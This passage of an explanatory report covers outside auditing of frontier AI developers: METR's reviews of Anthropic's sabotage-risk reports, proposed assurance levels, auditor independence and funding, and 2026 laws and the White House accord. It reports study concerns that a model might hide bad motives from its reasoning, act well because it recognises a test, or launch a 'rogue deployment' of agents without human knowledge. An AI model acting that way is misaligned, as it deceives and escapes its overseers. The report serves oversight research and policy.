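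The checklist uncovered an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Anthropic's staff had the training records all along but apparently had not looked closely enough until an outsider asked.

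Much of the other evidence was harder to test.

| Subject | What Anthropic provided | What METR could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective computing power | Estimates and some of the method | Not whether the estimates were accurate |
| Accuracy of the software that monitors the models | Evidence in reply to a question | No test of its own, because its collection of bad behaviour did not match what the monitors looked for |
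| Answers to the checklist | Written answers, which METR may not publish | No substantial inconsistency with what one employee said |
| Internal complaints | A statement that no one had reported a breach of safety policy related to sabotage | Only that Anthropic had said so |

METR wanted to interview several employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. That is a weak check, because if one in ten knowledgeable employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, a single interview would have only a 10 per cent chance of reaching such a person. Raising the chance to 90 per cent would take 22 interviews (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). This calculation assumes METR picked people at random, but volunteers may differ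 from colleagues who stay silent.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with the report. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had made changes. None of the issues was serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

Two of the three remaining issues were that a model might learn to behave badly without spelling out a bad motive in its reasoning, and that it might recognise a test and behave well for that reason. METR considered these problems unlikely to matter much for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited. That makes the conclusion hard to apply to a stronger model, even if the company follows the same process.

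The review also shows why outsiders need good internal records. Anthropic's case relied partly on having found no worrying incidents, and METR recommended that the company put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. METR says the company made no changes and that both sides understood the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. But that understanding was informal, and a reviewer who had reached a more damaging verdict could have done little to enforce it.

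*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did not mean to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The sabotage review does fall somewhat short of an audit, because METR mostly judged whether Anthropic's argument supported Anthropic's own conclusion. No outside standard specified how low the risk had to be.

### The reviews of 2026

Later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

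METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available before a release, so a board deciding whether to launch would have received a less confident opinion from METR.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk could still be low, since the criticism is of the argument. But the finding matters because it shows that METR was willing to publish criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs.

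In both cases, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's text and published a review of each. For the research section, METR (2026) attached an appendix to both reviews explaining how they differ. This prevents a company from fixing a document after criticism and leaving readers to think the reviewer found nothing wrong.

METR also tried comparing several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also provided non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

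METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is more useful to the public than four separate company reports would be, because the same people asked the same questions at each company. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could have declined.

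### Four levels of assurance

Readers can tell little about how thorough a check was from words such as "reviewed" and "audited". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would make this explicit. The level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

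| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor still has to assume | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
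| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues say their cost figures are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

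The developer in the earlier example told its board, "We tested every model version for dangerous abilities before staff could use it." At AAL-1, the auditor would read the testing policy, interview the head of testing and run some tests on one system. The auditor might notice that the policy set no consequence for a failed test, but would have to rely largely on the company's word about whether staff followed the policy.

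An AAL-2 auditor would pick versions from the company's records, repeat some of the tests and interview staff in several departments. These checks should expose a team that was careless or reported only its best results. The auditor would probably still miss the 40 versions that nobody had registered.

At AAL-3, auditors would continuously monitor the company's computers and could compare the work done on them with the list of declared models. A large undeclared training run would show up as unexplained computing time. At AAL-4, auditors would not trust the monitoring equipment. They would make unannounced visits, take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who revealed hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between rival governments, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

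The two higher levels are out of reach mainly because the tools don't exist yet. Accounting for all of a company's computing power is technically difficult. Auditors would also need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and a way to prove that a particular training run produced a particular model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a secure environment that lets the developer and the evaluator each protect their secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The estimated dates of early and late 2027 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

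There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full time evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. Most specialise in one danger, such as biological weapons or deception, so a full audit of a company would need a lead auditor who hires several groups and takes responsibility for the combined result.

Many of the people who proposed the levels work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles unusually well, but they also stand to gain work and influence if the proposal succeeds. The case for AAL-2 is still strong, because the Anthropic checklist showed that a company's sincere statement about its own training can be wrong. The case for spending much more on AAL-3 depends on how likely developers are to deceive their auditors,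 and there is little evidence about that in AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud.

An internal audit function would make the higher levels easier to reach but would not replace them. Brundage and colleagues consider such a unit not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. At AAL-2 and above, outside auditors can use the unit's files to decide where to look, but must base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

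Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding its worst records. They also want a quick way to settle disputes about access, since a refusal is sometimes legitimate. Export controls, for example, may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information.

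### When a finding expires

Because findings about AI go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions no longer holds.

In the dosage case, a finding might read: "This assistant met the limit for dangerous medical answers in English and Tagalog, with this set of weights, these filters and these instructions." When the training team changed the mix of examples to reduce refusals, the weights would change and the finding would lapse, so nobody would have to guess whether the change was related to medicine. The product page could no longer show the assistant as tested until someone repeated the medical test.

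Applying such a strict rule to every small change would be impractical, because developers alter their systems constantly and auditors would never finish. The auditor and the company need to agree beforehand on what counts as a material change. Finance has rough conventions for how large an error must be before it matters to investors, but Brundage and colleagues found no such conventions for AI. A sensible starting point might be to suspend the findings about dangerous behaviour after any change to the weights, and to use software to test whether smaller changes affect the results.

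Brundage and colleagues also suggest a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, an extra review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on the running product. An outside auditor can do some of the automated checking without the company's help. One early tool, stampr-AI, regularly queries a public model and looks for changes in its characteristic pattern of answers, so users don't have to rely on the developer to announce an update.

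### Who chooses and pays

A developer that hires its own outside auditor can choose a lenient firm, and the firm knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is unwelcome. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the rubber-stamping in finance before the 2008 crisis. The Gujarat experiment is the best direct evidence that taking this choice away from the audited company makes auditors report more honestly.

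A rule that payment must not depend on the result is necessary but not sufficient, because the company can still reward a friendly auditor with future work. It can also use access to its models as a reward. METR says that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A company could withdraw this after a harsh review without cancelling a contract. METR's critical review of Anthropic's research section is some evidence that this pressure has not stopped it from criticizing companies, though readers cannot see what a reviewer left out.

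Limits on the share of yearly fees an auditor may earn from one client are common elsewhere, and are typically 10 or 15 per cent. They would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm whose only income was equal fees from six developers would receive about 17 per cent from each, and would need a seventh client to get below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that audit firms could also work for companies outside frontier AI.

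They list several other ways to pay for audits, and would like to see progress on them by the end of 2026.

Insurers could pay the outside auditors. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know the true risk, because it loses money if the auditor is too lenient. This works best for ordinary harms such as faulty code or leaked data. An insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe far larger than the policy's limit, since its loss stops there. Insurers in several countries have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies, and a company without cover has no insurer to send an auditor.

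Large customers, such as hospitals or government departments, could pay for an audit before they buy. They care about the result but might examine only the product they use, and each has an incentive to wait for another customer to pay.

A regulator or an industry body could collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors. This comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat. Six audits at $1 million each would cost $6 million a year, which a levy of 0.2 per cent of revenue would cover even if each of the six developers earned only $500 million a year. The main risk is that whoever runs the fund comes under the industry's influence or hires the cheapest auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but the existing evidence best supports a levy with assigned auditors.

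Owning shares in the audited company can also compromise an auditor's independence. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in companies where they used to work, and often cannot sell them quickly because the companies are private. Excluding all of these people would leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

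### Who checks the outside auditors

This concern predates the current models. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 of those people and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. They found that AI audits were so poorly defined that it was hard to verify whether a system had been audited. They recommended requiring independent audits against clear standards, publishing the main findings and evaluating or accrediting the auditors.

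Part of this had begun by 2026. Eight evaluation organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the forum published its first standards, AEF-1. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 disclose conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and accept no payment that depends on the result. But the forum's members wrote these rules for themselves, and the forum cannot stop anyone else from selling audits.

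Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would inspect audits and could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Unlike the standards board that Manheim and colleagues proposed, it would mainly work to catch bad audits, although it would also need good standards to judge them against.

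Commercial auditors have also asked for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both pieces come from firms that sell assurance and have an interest in rules that keep rivals out. The argument about price is still plausible, and it fits what happened in Gujarat.

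Governments could examine the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it publishes a fair amount about its methods. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially fewer resources. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But they may have political reasons to be lenient or harsh, and they too can work out of public view. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House said in August 2026 it would not publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. A developer can say its model passed such a check, but customers cannot tell what the check involved.

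### What the rules require

Few laws require an outsider to check a frontier developer's internal work. The table gives the position on 6 December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | What the developer must have checked or disclose | Who does the checking | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, including how the company uses outside assessors; reports of serious incidents | State authorities; no outside audit required | January 2026 |
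| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | State authorities; no outside audit required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An audit every year | An independent auditor | Law from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it and whose models pose systemic risk | Tests of the model before release and afterwards | Independent outside evaluators, if the developer can find qualified ones | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025 |
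| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | The company's safety controls | An external auditor whom the company hires | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The report says California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, which is a serious gap in a policy that relies on verification.

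Internal audit findings can have legal consequences under SB 53, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the framework commits a developer to a test before every release, and internal auditors find that staff skipped it twice, the company now has a record of a possible breach of the law. Its lawyers will want to know about that before it publishes another statement. This legal risk could tempt a company to keep its auditors away from anything it has promised in public, or to promise less.

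Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The first audits are more than a year away, but an auditor who arrives in 2028 will need records from 2027. A developer that waits until 2028 to start logging model versions and release decisions will have few of those records.

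Signatories to the European code agree to assign responsibility inside the company, under Commitment 8, and to accept independent external evaluation. The code exempts a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and a developer that searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it makes the duty weakest where the shortage is worst. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

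The external evaluations under the code mainly concern the model. An evaluator could find that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons without learning whether the company would have stopped the release of a model that did. Illinois's yearly audit requirement is the most likely of the rules in the table to cover a company's internal process, though much depends on how auditors interpret it.

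Maximum fines vary widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. A fine of $1 million is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so by itself it would give a large developer little reason to pay for one.

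The state laws use revenue to define who is covered, which avoids some of the trouble with New York City's law on hiring software. Regulators still have to notice when a report is missing or when an audit examined very little.

### The White House accord

The most immediate deadlines come from the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an agreement with no legal force that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking by models, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress.

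President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the government announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Among the critics, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

The original accord had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates with a government task force in early December. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim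 to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments include several parts of a sound arrangement: people inside the company who watch the models, someone outside who checks, and directors who hear the result. Stan points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow task and keep the commitment without ever receiving a report.

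The order of the dates also causes a problem. An auditor who starts at the end of December may have to wait a month for the internal standards, and until then can judge the company only against its existing safety framework or an outside standard. The board committee is supposed to meet by the end of January. An AAL-2 audit takes several months, so the committee will at best have early results from a limited audit. Unless an auditor was already at work, the directors will mostly be reviewing what management tells them.

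At the first meeting, a board can still ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor may not see, who can end the contract and which findings the company will publish. It can also set the date that the accord leaves out. If the directors ask for a first report by June and say what level of assurance they expect, the auditor has a reason to resist a narrower task, and the company will find it harder to explain a missing report.
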